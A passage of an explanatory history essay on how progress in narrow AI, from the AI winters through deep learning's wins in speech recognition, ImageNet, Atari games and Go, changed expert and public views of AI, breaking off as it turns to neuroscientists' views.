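# How Progress in Narrow AI Changed Expert and Public Attitudes to Artificial Intelligence

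## What was the long stagnation in AI, and was it real?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science concerned with making machines do things people use their minds for, such as playing chess, understanding speech or recognising a face. Almost everything the field produced in its first half-century was narrow AI, meaning systems built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program could only play chess. General AI, often shortened to AGI, would be a system able to do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. Several of the field's founders were aiming for general AI and expected it within a few decades.

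For a long time, many researchers and outsiders thought that AI was advancing slowly or not at all. That opinion changed only after about 2010, when narrow systems began to improve quickly and in public view. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall after disappointed expectations. Popular histories usually count two, one from 1974 to 1980 and another from 1987 into the 1990s. Few people dispute the second, but the first may not have happened, at least not in the way people usually describe it.

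### Rules and examples

This history involves two ways of building AI. In symbolic AI, a programmer writes facts and rules in a form people can read, and the program combines them by logic and search. To stack three blocks with a robot arm, for example, the program lists the possible moves, then the moves possible after each of those, until it finds a sequence that ends with a tower. People supply all of the program's knowledge and can inspect every step it takes.

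A neural network contains no written rules. It is a model made of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections, or weights, come from data. An early example was the Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s with US military money. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh describes it in *Between the Booms*, a column in Communications of the ACM: a crude 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. A single unit of this kind multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *b*. With two inputs, it switches on when

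w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > b

To train the unit, an engineer shows it labelled examples, such as pictures of squares and circles. If the unit answers correctly, its weights stay the same. If it stays off when it should switch on, the training procedure raises the weights on the active inputs, and if it switches on when it should stay off, the procedure lowers them. If there are weights that sort the pictures correctly, the unit will settle on them after enough examples, without anyone programming in a definition of a square.

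One layer of weights cannot do much, however. Take the rule "switch on if exactly one of the two inputs is on". The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *b* cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed *b*. But then their sum exceeds *b* too, and the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1, which is wrong. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out limits of this general sort in a 1969 book, and neural networks dropped out of mainstream computer science. Extra layers between input and output remove the limit, at the price of a new problem: which of the many weights is to blame for an error? In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to answer that with backpropagation. The method measures the error *E* at the output, works backwards through the layers to find how much *E* would change with each weight,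 and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces *E*:

w ← w − η ∂E/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, still rests on this idea.

From the 1970s well into the 1990s, though, "AI" in most computer science departments meant symbolic AI. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another Communications of the ACM column, Haigh found that the major textbooks of the time dealt entirely with symbolic methods. Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences of her 1983 textbook. People who concluded in those years that AI had stalled were therefore judging symbolic AI and hardly considering neural networks.

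### The promises and the Lighthill report

Earlier forecasts help explain the disappointment. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that this was "not scientific writing". *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) argues that such predictions also helped raise money and drew in the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the US Defense Department body that became the main funder of American AI. By 1960 Simon was predicting that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years". The roboticist Hans Moravec later described "a web of increasing exaggeration", in which researchers who had delivered far less than they promised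 ARPA did not dare to promise less when they applied again, and so promised more.

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and in 1973 the council published his survey and comments from four other scientists in what is now called the *Lighthill Report*. Lighthill sorted AI research into three groups. He found some respectable results in two of them, practical automation and computer models of the brain and nervous system. The third, which he called a bridge category between the other two, consisted of robots and programs that mimic human abilities without doing a useful job. He found progress there so discouraging that he doubted whether AI was a single field.

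Lighthill also noticed that programs succeeded when their makers had built in detailed knowledge of one problem. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer data. General methods had done badly, which he attributed mainly to the combinatorial explosion.

A program with *b* choices at each step that must look *d* steps ahead faces b^d possible sequences. A chess position offers roughly 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead (five by each side) means checking about 35^10, or 2.8 million billion, sequences. A computer checking a million of them every second would need 87 years. Better hardware barely helps, since a machine 35 times as fast can search only one move further in the same time. Programmers can prune the search with heuristics (rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising branches), but somebody has to find good ones for each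 kind of problem. The outlook worsened as computer scientists developed a theory of how hard problems are and found that many central problems in planning, learning and reasoning were NP-complete or harder. In practice, this meant that nobody knew a method that would solve every case without the computing time exploding as the cases grew.

John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, answered Lighthill in a *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that Lighthill's three groups left out the field's real subject, the study of problem solving for its own sake, in animals or machines. But he admitted that some colleagues had been over-optimistic about general theorem provers, wished that the inventors of general schemes would state their hopes "in a more guarded form", and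 called AI research "only moderately successful". He and Lighthill disagreed more about whether AI was a science worth funding than about how much it had achieved.

### Why hand-written rules ran out

General search seemed hopeless, so the obvious remedy was to give programs more knowledge and smaller worlds. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, finished at MIT in 1971, could hold a typed conversation about coloured blocks on a simulated table. It could tell what the word "it" referred to and answer questions about its own actions. Students read extracts from one such conversation for decades, but Winograd later said that he had scripted it carefully and that the program never worked reliably, even on blocks.

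Expert systems, symbolic programs that apply hand-written rules taken from specialists, put the same remedy to commercial use. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor, wrote candidate rules, and ran them on test cases. The engineer then traced each mistake back through the chain of rules that had produced it and asked the doctor for a correction. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into manufacturing plans. It began with 480 rules, and DEC estimated that XCON and a related system saved the company more than $40 million a year.

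Governments then put money into AI, much of it out of fear of Japan. In 1981 the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year national computing programme. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford researcher behind DENDRAL, toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the threat. Garvey points out that the Japanese plan included no commercial products. The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, worth about a billion dollars over a decade, and Britain and the European Community started their own programmes.

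A computer maker like DEC keeps changing its products, and each change can make the old rules in an expert system wrong. According to Haigh, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989. Few other firms could afford anything like that. Companies that had bought the software to replace scarce experts found that they needed to hire new experts to maintain it. The market collapsed after 1987. By contrast, relational databases, which also moved from university prototypes to startups at about this time, became standard equipment in business.

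Everyday knowledge was even harder to write down than expert knowledge. "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" look alike but have different grammar, and a rule-based program needs to be told that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in the 1980s to write down enough of this background knowledge for a machine to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that this would take 2,000 person-years. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but it still can't learn the rest by reading.

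Nobody could write the rules for perception. People cannot explain how they recognise a friend or pick up a cup, though a chess player can explain much of what makes a move strong. Lighthill reported that robots of the day used large amounts of computer time just to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes, and that even the eye-hand coordination an octopus can learn was proving formidably difficult. This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. His explanation was that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning only recently, so the skills that feel effortless rely on the most machinery in the brain.

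### The 1984 panel

Some researchers worried about a crash while the boom was still growing. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a panel discussed "The Dark Ages of AI". Reference works trace the phrase "AI winter" to that meeting, but their accounts do not match the record. *AI Winter* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, credits the phrase to Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, and an archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, describes them delivering the warning in person. The encyclopedia entry also repeats the writer Daniel Crevier's theory that a winter begins as a chain reaction, in which researchers turn cynical, the press follows, funders withdraw, and serious research stops.

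The published transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, lists six speakers. Minsky is not one of them, and his name comes up only once, in an anecdote about a different event. Drew McDermott of Yale introduced the discussion and mentioned the phrase "AI Winter", which he said "some" people were already using. He also described a worst case for the next five years, which he did not think likely. In it, the Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll", the Fifth Generation goes nowhere, every startup fails, the money dries up, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

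The domino theory does not appear in the transcript either, and two of the speakers rejected parts of it. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He said large companies were setting up AI groups full of people with hardly any training in AI, and he feared that the groups would disappoint and the companies' presidents would complain to officials at the top of the Defense Department. John McDermott, the Carnegie Mellon professor who had designed XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI; he thought they would just become better informed. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for ARPA (by then renamed DARPA), expected government funding to hold up and probably grow.

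Schank came closest. The companies did lose patience, and DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and later shifted its computing money towards fast numerical machines. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the disaster was unfolding just as Drew McDermott had described. That slightly overstates it, since the Fifth Generation project ran until 1992 and DARPA's speech recognition work went well, but Haigh is broadly right. Haigh and Garvey barely mention the press in their accounts of the crash.

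### What stalled, and when

"Stagnation" could refer to funding, to reputation, to results, or to results set against what people had promised. The four did not move together.

Funding fell twice, and the first fall was uneven. In Britain, the Lighthill report led funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. American agencies had already stopped funding machine translation after a damning official review in 1966, and in 1973 Congress barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military use, which hurt the few laboratories that depended on its grants. Moravec remembered contracts worth two million dollars a year shrinking to almost nothing. Garvey treats these events as the bust that ended the first boom. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, described the period more mildly in *Conferences, Books, and Funding* (2013), writing that support for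 basic research "grew and then waned a bit".

Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, from Communications of the ACM. He argues that the laboratories that lost ARPA money were the famous ones, and that because their members went on to give the keynotes and write the memoirs, their bad years came to be remembered as the whole field's. He looked instead at SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, the ACM, which had 1,241 members in 1973, about double the 1969 figure. By mid-1978, after what were supposedly the worst years, it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. The field's international conference drew nearly 1,000 people in 1977.

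These figures count people interested in AI, not grants. A society's membership can grow while its best-funded laboratories shrink, so Haigh and Garvey can both be right about what they measured. But the figures are hard to reconcile with a general decline in the field. In the next slump, by contrast, combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh. Startups could not find investors, and research grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students. Haigh accepts this slump as a real winter that lasted two decades, but cautions that it may have been mostly American and British. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

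Outside Britain, AI's reputation held up better in the 1970s than is commonly believed, but it later fell a long way. In Google's corpus of English-language books, mentions of artificial intelligence grew through the 1970s, rose sharply in the 1980s and then fell. By 2010 they were below a third of their peak and still falling. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010, though four of its first ten winners had come from AI.

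People who still worked on AI learned to call it something else. Companies that had sold rule-based decision software as "expert systems" in the 1980s sold it as "business logic" in the 1990s. Neural network researchers called their work machine learning or pattern recognition. Haigh explains that they avoided the AI label because it carried a stigma and because the symbolic researchers who dominated the AI societies made them feel unwelcome. In a talk on *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, he describes AI as a brand that shrank to cover only symbolic work. As late as 2011, Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few accepted.

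Researchers kept producing results under these other names. IBM, for example, did not regard its work on speech recognition as AI. Fred Jelinek's group there gave up trying to teach computers grammar and trained a statistical model on text instead. The model estimated how likely each English word is to follow another, and the system used this to choose between words that sound alike. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust suit. In 1984 the system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed all night to process one sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could take usable dictation.

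Neural networks had a less publicised success in recognising handwritten characters, a task that Lighthill had written in 1972 appeared "completely out of reach". From the mid-1980s, researchers at Bell Labs trained them on handwritten digits supplied by the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the technology went into commercial machines that read cheques.

AI research kept producing results, but they were easy to miss. Each system did one job, neural networks remained a minority interest until the 2010s, and observers who looked only for the label "AI" missed work that went by other names. People also tend to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, which researchers call the AI effect.

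AI fell short of its promises in every one of these decades. The chess champion that Simon and Newell had predicted arrived in 1997, 29 years after their deadline, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In 1960 Simon gave machines 25 years to replace every human function in an organisation, but in 1985 DEC's engineers were still patching XCON's rules. Haigh notes that other branches of computing, including graphics and databases, also made extravagant forecasts in this period and eventually beat them, so hype alone does not explain AI's bad name. The forecasts that damaged AI's reputation were the ones about general AI. By 2000 there were machines that could read cheques and others that could take dictation, but neither kind could do the other's task.

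## Which narrow systems ended the impression of stagnation?

Neural networks changed researchers' minds, first with results in speech recognition, then in image recognition in 2012, and then in games. Two of the most famous victories of machines over people did little to change expert opinion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, and IBM's Watson beat two record-setting champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, a little after the first speech recognition results.

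### Deep Blue, Watson and the AI effect

Deep Blue won its six-game match by 3½ to 2½. It was a search program that used purpose-built chips to examine around 200 million positions a second. At that speed, checking all 35^10 sequences of ten moves would take more than five months. Deep Blue avoided most of this work with alpha-beta pruning, an already decades-old method that abandons a line of play as soon as the program finds a reply that refutes it. In the best case, pruning cuts the count to about 2 × 35^5, or 105 million positions, which takes half a second. A scoring function rated the position at the end of each line on features such as king safety. IBM's engineers had chosen most of those features by hand, with help from grandmasters.

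AI researchers already understood this. They learned from the match that chips had become fast enough to beat Kasparov, but they gained nothing they could use on problems other than chess. Sceptics could also point to Go, in which players place stones on a 19-by-19 board and a typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. Two months after the match, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go.

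Watson had a harder task, since *Jeopardy!* clues are full of puns and can be about anything. IBM began the project around 2005. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Watson searched millions of stored documents for phrases statistically similar to the clue. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 and $21,600 for its human opponents, but it answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". IBM's engineers had combined many language-processing techniques and tuned the whole system for one quiz format. Other researchers could admire the engineering without concluding that machines were close to understanding English.

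AI enthusiasts had long blamed this kind of response on the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think*, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems to show. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that whenever researchers work out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it mere computation.

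The complaint is sometimes unfair, because people can have a good reason to reclassify an ability. Chess had prestige as a test of intelligence because people who play it well usually need planning, concentration and years of learning. Deep Blue played it superbly but could do nothing else. Treating chess as a sign of broader intelligence had therefore been a mistake, and dropping it as a test corrected that mistake. Such a change can fairly be called a correction rather than an excuse if the critic can say what is missing and name in advance a test that would show it. Many critics could do this after 1997. They wanted machines that could learn, handle sights and sounds, and play Go.

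### Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012

By the 2000s a standard speech recogniser had two main parts. The first, a hidden Markov model, treated each word as a chain of states, each a fragment of a sound, and tracked which states could follow which. The second scored how well each short slice of the recording fitted each state. For decades engineers had done this scoring with Gaussian mixture models, which describe the typical sound of each state as a blend of bell curves.

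Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of backpropagation, spent the summer of 2009 on a project at Microsoft with two of his graduate students. They used a deep neural network for the scoring and left the rest of the recogniser unchanged. The network took in several neighbouring slices at once and gave a probability for every state. Haigh, drawing on the journalist Cade Metz, reports that within months the three had matched a system Microsoft had worked on for more than ten years. Another of Hinton's students took the technique to Google, which soon put it into Android phones.

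Researchers compared speech recognisers on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. They usually measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) reports an error rate of 23.6% for a recogniser with the older scoring method and 17.0% for one with a deep network. Depth itself seemed to help, because a deep network with wide enough layers also beat a shallow one with the same number of weights.

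That comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because 23.6% was not the old method's lowest error rate. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that Cambridge University had reached 19.3% in 2000 and had attributed the result to "careful engineering". Deep networks let several laboratories reach 12–14% with much simpler systems. IBM reached 8.0% in 2015, when the usual estimate for human listeners was about 4%.

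Speech researchers switched quickly to deep networks. In 2012 Hinton, Deng and colleagues, from four research groups that had often been rivals, published *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, an overview in which deep networks beat the older models on a range of tests, "sometimes by a large margin". Two years later deep networks were a central part of nearly all the leading recognisers, according to *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014). People outside the field had less reason to notice, since they saw only that new phones took dictation better.

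### The 2012 ImageNet contest

Image recognition changed far more publicly, because it had an annual contest. The contest grew out of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group began building at Princeton in 2007. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Li met a good deal of scepticism and was hardly thinking about neural networks at the time. Her group took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, gathered candidate pictures from search engines, and then paid people online to check them. The team's slides list 49,000 workers in 167 countries. The collection eventually held about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, while earlier datasets mostly had tens of thousands of images.

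From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly competition on a subset of 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,281,167 training images for the 2012 contest, 50,000 for checking progress and 100,000 for the final test. Entrants never saw the correct labels for the test images, but sent in their programs' answers for the organisers to mark. Some categories were hard even for people to tell apart, since 120 were breeds of dog.

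Each image carried one official label, but a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. To avoid punishing a program that named the apple, the organisers allowed five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five guesses is the official label. If d_ij is 0 when guess *j* on image *i* is right and 1 when it is wrong, then over *N* images

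error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d_ij

The minimum is 0 if any of the five guesses is right, so the sum counts the failures. A program guessing at random would be wrong on 99,500 of the 100,000 test images.

The winning entry in 2012 had a top-5 error of 15.3%, and the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. The winner used extra training images, but with only the images that the organisers supplied, the same team had an error of 16.4% and would still have won easily. The next two teams after Tokyo were within a percentage point of it, and the 2011 winner had scored 25.8% on a slightly different set of categories. The established methods had similar error rates and had almost stopped improving, while the new entry's error rate was about ten points lower.

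The newcomer was a neural network now known as AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network with eight layers of weights, 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers. The first five layers were convolutional, a design that Yann LeCun had developed at Bell Labs for reading handwritten digits. In a convolutional layer, the network slides a small grid of weights across the picture and applies the same weights at every position, so it can detect a pattern learned in one corner anywhere else. AlexNet's first layer had 96 grids, each 11 pixels by 11 in three colours, for a total of about 35,000 weights. If every input had been connected to every unit in that layer with its own weight, the layer would have needed about 44 billion.

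Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained the network with the backpropagation of the 1980s and some practical improvements. Older networks passed each unit's total input through an S-shaped curve. The curve flattens out for large inputs, so the error gradient shrinks towards zero and the weights barely change. Krizhevsky and his colleagues instead used max(0, x), which keeps rising for positive inputs, and in one small test this made training six times as fast. To stop the network from memorising its training pictures, they trained it on shifted and mirrored copies and switched off a random half of the units in two of its layers at every step.

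They also needed a lot of arithmetic. The team trained the network on two consumer graphics processors, chips made for video games that can do many small calculations at once. Each had 3 gigabytes of memory, and the training took five to six days. The team wrote that faster processors and bigger datasets should be enough to improve its results.

### How computer vision researchers came round

Neural networks were unfashionable in 2012, even among machine learning researchers. In Communications of the ACM in 2017, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, recalled an old joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of getting into NIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems.

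Researchers had reasons to distrust neural networks. Many preferred support vector machines, which sort examples by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Training one is a convex problem, which means that if the error is pictured as a landscape, it has a single valley, and walking downhill always leads to the best solution. A neural network's landscape can have many valleys, and nobody could prove that training would end in a good one. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history based partly on anonymous interviews with French researchers, describes how LeCun's circle fought this objection. When NIPS turned down their papers in 2007, they drove participants to a Vancouver hotel for their own meeting, where LeCun gave a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" One interviewee remembered that nobody wanted to have lunch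 with LeCun when he visited their laboratory.

Vision researchers also objected to neural networks because they thought that the way to understand vision was to design a program's features by hand, writing procedures to pick out edges, corners and patches of texture. In the year AlexNet won, the field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because the reviewers thought that, since it used neural networks, it gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe the rejection in the prologue to a 2017 reprint of their AlexNet paper.

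Malik was one of the doubters. He had told Hinton that the vision community would need to see results on the real photographs it used, because it regarded the small image sets popular with neural network researchers as toys. He attended the October 2012 workshop where the Toronto team presented its results. Everyone was impressed, he wrote, but people argued about what the results meant. They questioned whether the method could find several objects in a cluttered scene or only name a whole picture, and whether other groups could reproduce it.

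A researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed gave a more dramatic account of the same workshop. The leading figures in vision were "all floored" as they saw ten years of refinement become obsolete. In this account, Krizhevsky was a 17-year-old who did not even understand a question about what happens when an object moves within the image. When Li asked LeCun whether the new models were so different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, he cheerfully replied that they were exactly the same. The details aren't reliable, since Krizhevsky was in his twenties and the error rates in the story do not match the official ones. The account is better evidence of how the defeat felt, five and a half years later, to the people who suffered it.

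Researchers answered Malik's questions within a year or two. Ross Girshick, Malik and other colleagues at Berkeley adapted AlexNet to find and outline separate objects. Their program scored 31.4 out of 100 on ImageNet's object-finding task, compared with 22.6 for the winner of the 2013 contest. However, their program had more training images. The contest entries listed by Russakovsky and colleagues show how fast other researchers moved.

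| Year | Teams | Winner in classification | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | NEC and partners | hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 4 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 6 | Toronto (AlexNet) | deep network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 24 | Clarifai | deep networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 36 | Google | deep network | 6.7% |

*Errors are for entries that used only the training images supplied; the categories changed between 2010 and 2012.*

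AlexNet was the only deep network among the leading entries in the 2012 ImageNet competition. A year later the vast majority of teams used deep networks, and by 2014 almost all did. Oxford's team, for example, came third in 2012 with hand-designed features and an error of 27.0%, then second in 2014 with networks of up to 19 layers and an error of 7.3%. These researchers had spent years on the methods they were dropping, so their switch is better evidence of a change in expert attitudes than praise for AlexNet would be.

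Early in 2015 Microsoft announced that a network from its Beijing laboratory had outperformed people on the 1,000 categories. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an error of 3.57% for that year's contest winner and 2.25% for the winner in 2017, the last year of the classification contest, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The human figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes mainly from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 test images. Many of the mistakes people make on this test also come from not knowing rare dog breeds. The networks were "superhuman" on this test, but no network at the time could follow what was happening in a picture as well as a child can.

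### Learning to play Atari games

The systems described so far all learned from examples that people had labelled. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, wanted a program that could learn from its own successes and failures. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues said that recent progress in vision and speech had motivated their work. They connected a deep network to arcade games from the 1980s, such as *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*. The network controlled the joystick and received the pixels on the screen and the score, but nobody told it what a ball or a spaceship was.

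The method, Q-learning, estimates a number Q(s, a) for each screen *s* and joystick action *a*: the total future score to expect after taking that action and playing well from then on. Suppose the program takes the action, gains *r* points and arrives at a new screen *s′*. If its estimates were right, on average Q(s, a) would equal

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where γ is slightly less than 1 and makes distant points count for a little less than immediate ones. Early in training the two sides differ a great deal, and backpropagation adjusts the network's weights to shrink the difference. Successive screens in a game look almost alike, which makes them poor training material, so the program stored its past experience and drew samples from it at random.

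The 2013 version played seven games, beating earlier programs on six and an expert human player on three. In a 2015 paper in *Nature*, DeepMind extended the test to 49 games, and the system reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29. Each game needed its own network, trained from scratch on the equivalent of 38 days of play, but the engineers used the same design and settings for all 49, even for games as different as a boxing game and a submarine game. This was unusual in a field used to programs like Deep Blue.

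The approach also had clear failures. In *Montezuma's Revenge* a player must climb ladders, dodge a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything, so a program that learns only from points has almost no information at first. DeepMind's player scored close to zero. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, dates success across a full set of 57 games to 2020. The 2013 result also had a precedent. In the early 1990s, a neural network called TD-Gammon had learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached the level of the best human players, but attempts to repeat this success in other games had mostly disappointed.

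### AlphaGo

The methods that worked for chess had not worked well for Go, for two reasons. With 250 moves to choose from at each turn, looking ten moves ahead means 250^10 sequences, and a computer checking a million a second would need about 30 billion years. Pruning helps, but it requires a way to score the position where the search stops. Chess programmers could start by counting pieces, but in Go all stones are alike, and a group that looks strong may turn out to be dead 50 moves later. Strong players judge this by intuition and find it hard to explain how.

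Progress in computer Go before AlphaGo came from Monte Carlo tree search, which the French programmer Rémi Coulom named in 2006. A program using it judges a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins, then spends more time on the moves that have done well. In March 2014 Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda, but only with a head start of four stones, a large handicap. When *Wired* asked soon afterwards how long it would take to beat a top professional on equal terms, Coulom guessed maybe ten years and added that he did not like making predictions.

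DeepMind kept the tree search and added two deep convolutional networks. David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues described the design in *Nature* in January 2016. The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. They first trained it on 30 million positions from games by strong human players, until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. They then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. They trained it on another 30 million positions that they generated, each from a separate game of self-play.

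During a game, AlphaGo explores from the current position by repeatedly choosing the move *a* that maximises

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average result so far of the lines that begin with that move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and *c* sets the balance between the two terms (the full formula has one more factor). The second term is large for moves that a good player would consider and that the search has not yet explored. It shrinks as N grows, so the choice depends increasingly on Q. When a line reaches a new position, AlphaGo rates it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end. When the search is over, AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most. Because the policy network reduces the number of moves considered at each position and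 the value network reduces how far ahead the search must look, AlphaGo could examine thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game startled the professional commentators. AlphaGo's policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move, after which AlphaGo played badly for some time.

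The win that Coulom had guessed was ten years away came in less than two. His guess had been reasonable. Nick Bostrom noted in a 2014 book that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and, at that rate, would need about another decade to beat the champion. Both estimates relied on a trend that deep networks broke. Some forecasters had expected a win sooner. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the designers of Deep Blue, predicted in 2007 that a machine would play at world-champion level within ten years. He was right about the date but wrong to expect that brute-force search would do it. The match therefore surprised people who had extrapolated from recent programs, but it was not entirely unforeseen.

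### Why these results persuaded people

A public test and a large margin helped, but they can't be the whole explanation. Watson had both, as millions of viewers watched it finish with more than three times the winnings of either opponent. Deep Blue had the public test. But neither system had a method that other researchers could use on their own problems.

Neural networks began to work well for speech recognition in 2009, which won over speech researchers. ImageNet added a test that outsiders could follow and experts could not easily dispute. Every entrant trained on the same kind of pictures, the organisers kept the test answers secret, and researchers in the field had accepted the contest before they knew who would win. The winners, Krizhevsky and his colleagues, also released their code, so doubters could check the result within weeks.

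Haigh notes that neural networks then won competitions in other fields, including recognising traffic signs and screening molecules as possible drugs. Cardon and colleagues interviewed a French pioneer of deep learning who had worked on speech, handwriting, text and social data, and had seen training data replace hand-built knowledge in all four. The pioneer compared this to the experience of people who had believed in a socialist regime all their lives and then saw it collapse. The computer scientist Bart Selman thought the decisive change was that machine perception had begun to work.

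The complaint that the Toronto team knew nothing about vision counts in the method's favour. If people with little background in a subject can beat its specialists by ten percentage points, the learning procedure must be replacing much of the specialists' knowledge. Deep Blue's engineers, by contrast, had needed help from grandmasters. The procedure did need far more data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s. LeCun's handwriting network of that time learned from a set of 9,298 digits, while AlexNet learned from more than a million photographs. This suggested that more data and computing power would bring further gains, and the ImageNet results of the next five years confirmed it. They did not settle whether success at many separate tasks would ever amount to general AI.

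The AI effect survived, but the criticism shifted from whether programs worked to whether they counted as intelligent. The robots that Lighthill wrote about in 1973 had struggled to tell everyday objects apart, while by 2015 a network could distinguish 120 breeds of dog. Judea Pearl, who won the 2011 Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities, later dismissed the new systems as "just fitting a curve to data", and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for the field.

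## How did neuroscientists' views of AI change?

The designers of the first neural networks borrowed the idea from the brain, but for decades most neuroscientists thought the networks had little in common with it. By the late 2010s, prominent neuroscientists were calling deep networks the best available models of the visual system. People often confuse that opinion with two others, that AI is a useful laboratory tool and that it is on the way to general intelligence, but a neuroscientist can hold any one of the three and reject the others.

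### Crick's objection

After backpropagation revived neural networks in 1986, some researchers hoped it would also explain how brains learn. Francis Crick, who had moved into neuroscience after co-discovering the structure of DNA, wrote in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (Crick, 1989) that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects". He and others thought it implausible that a real brain could carry out backpropagation.

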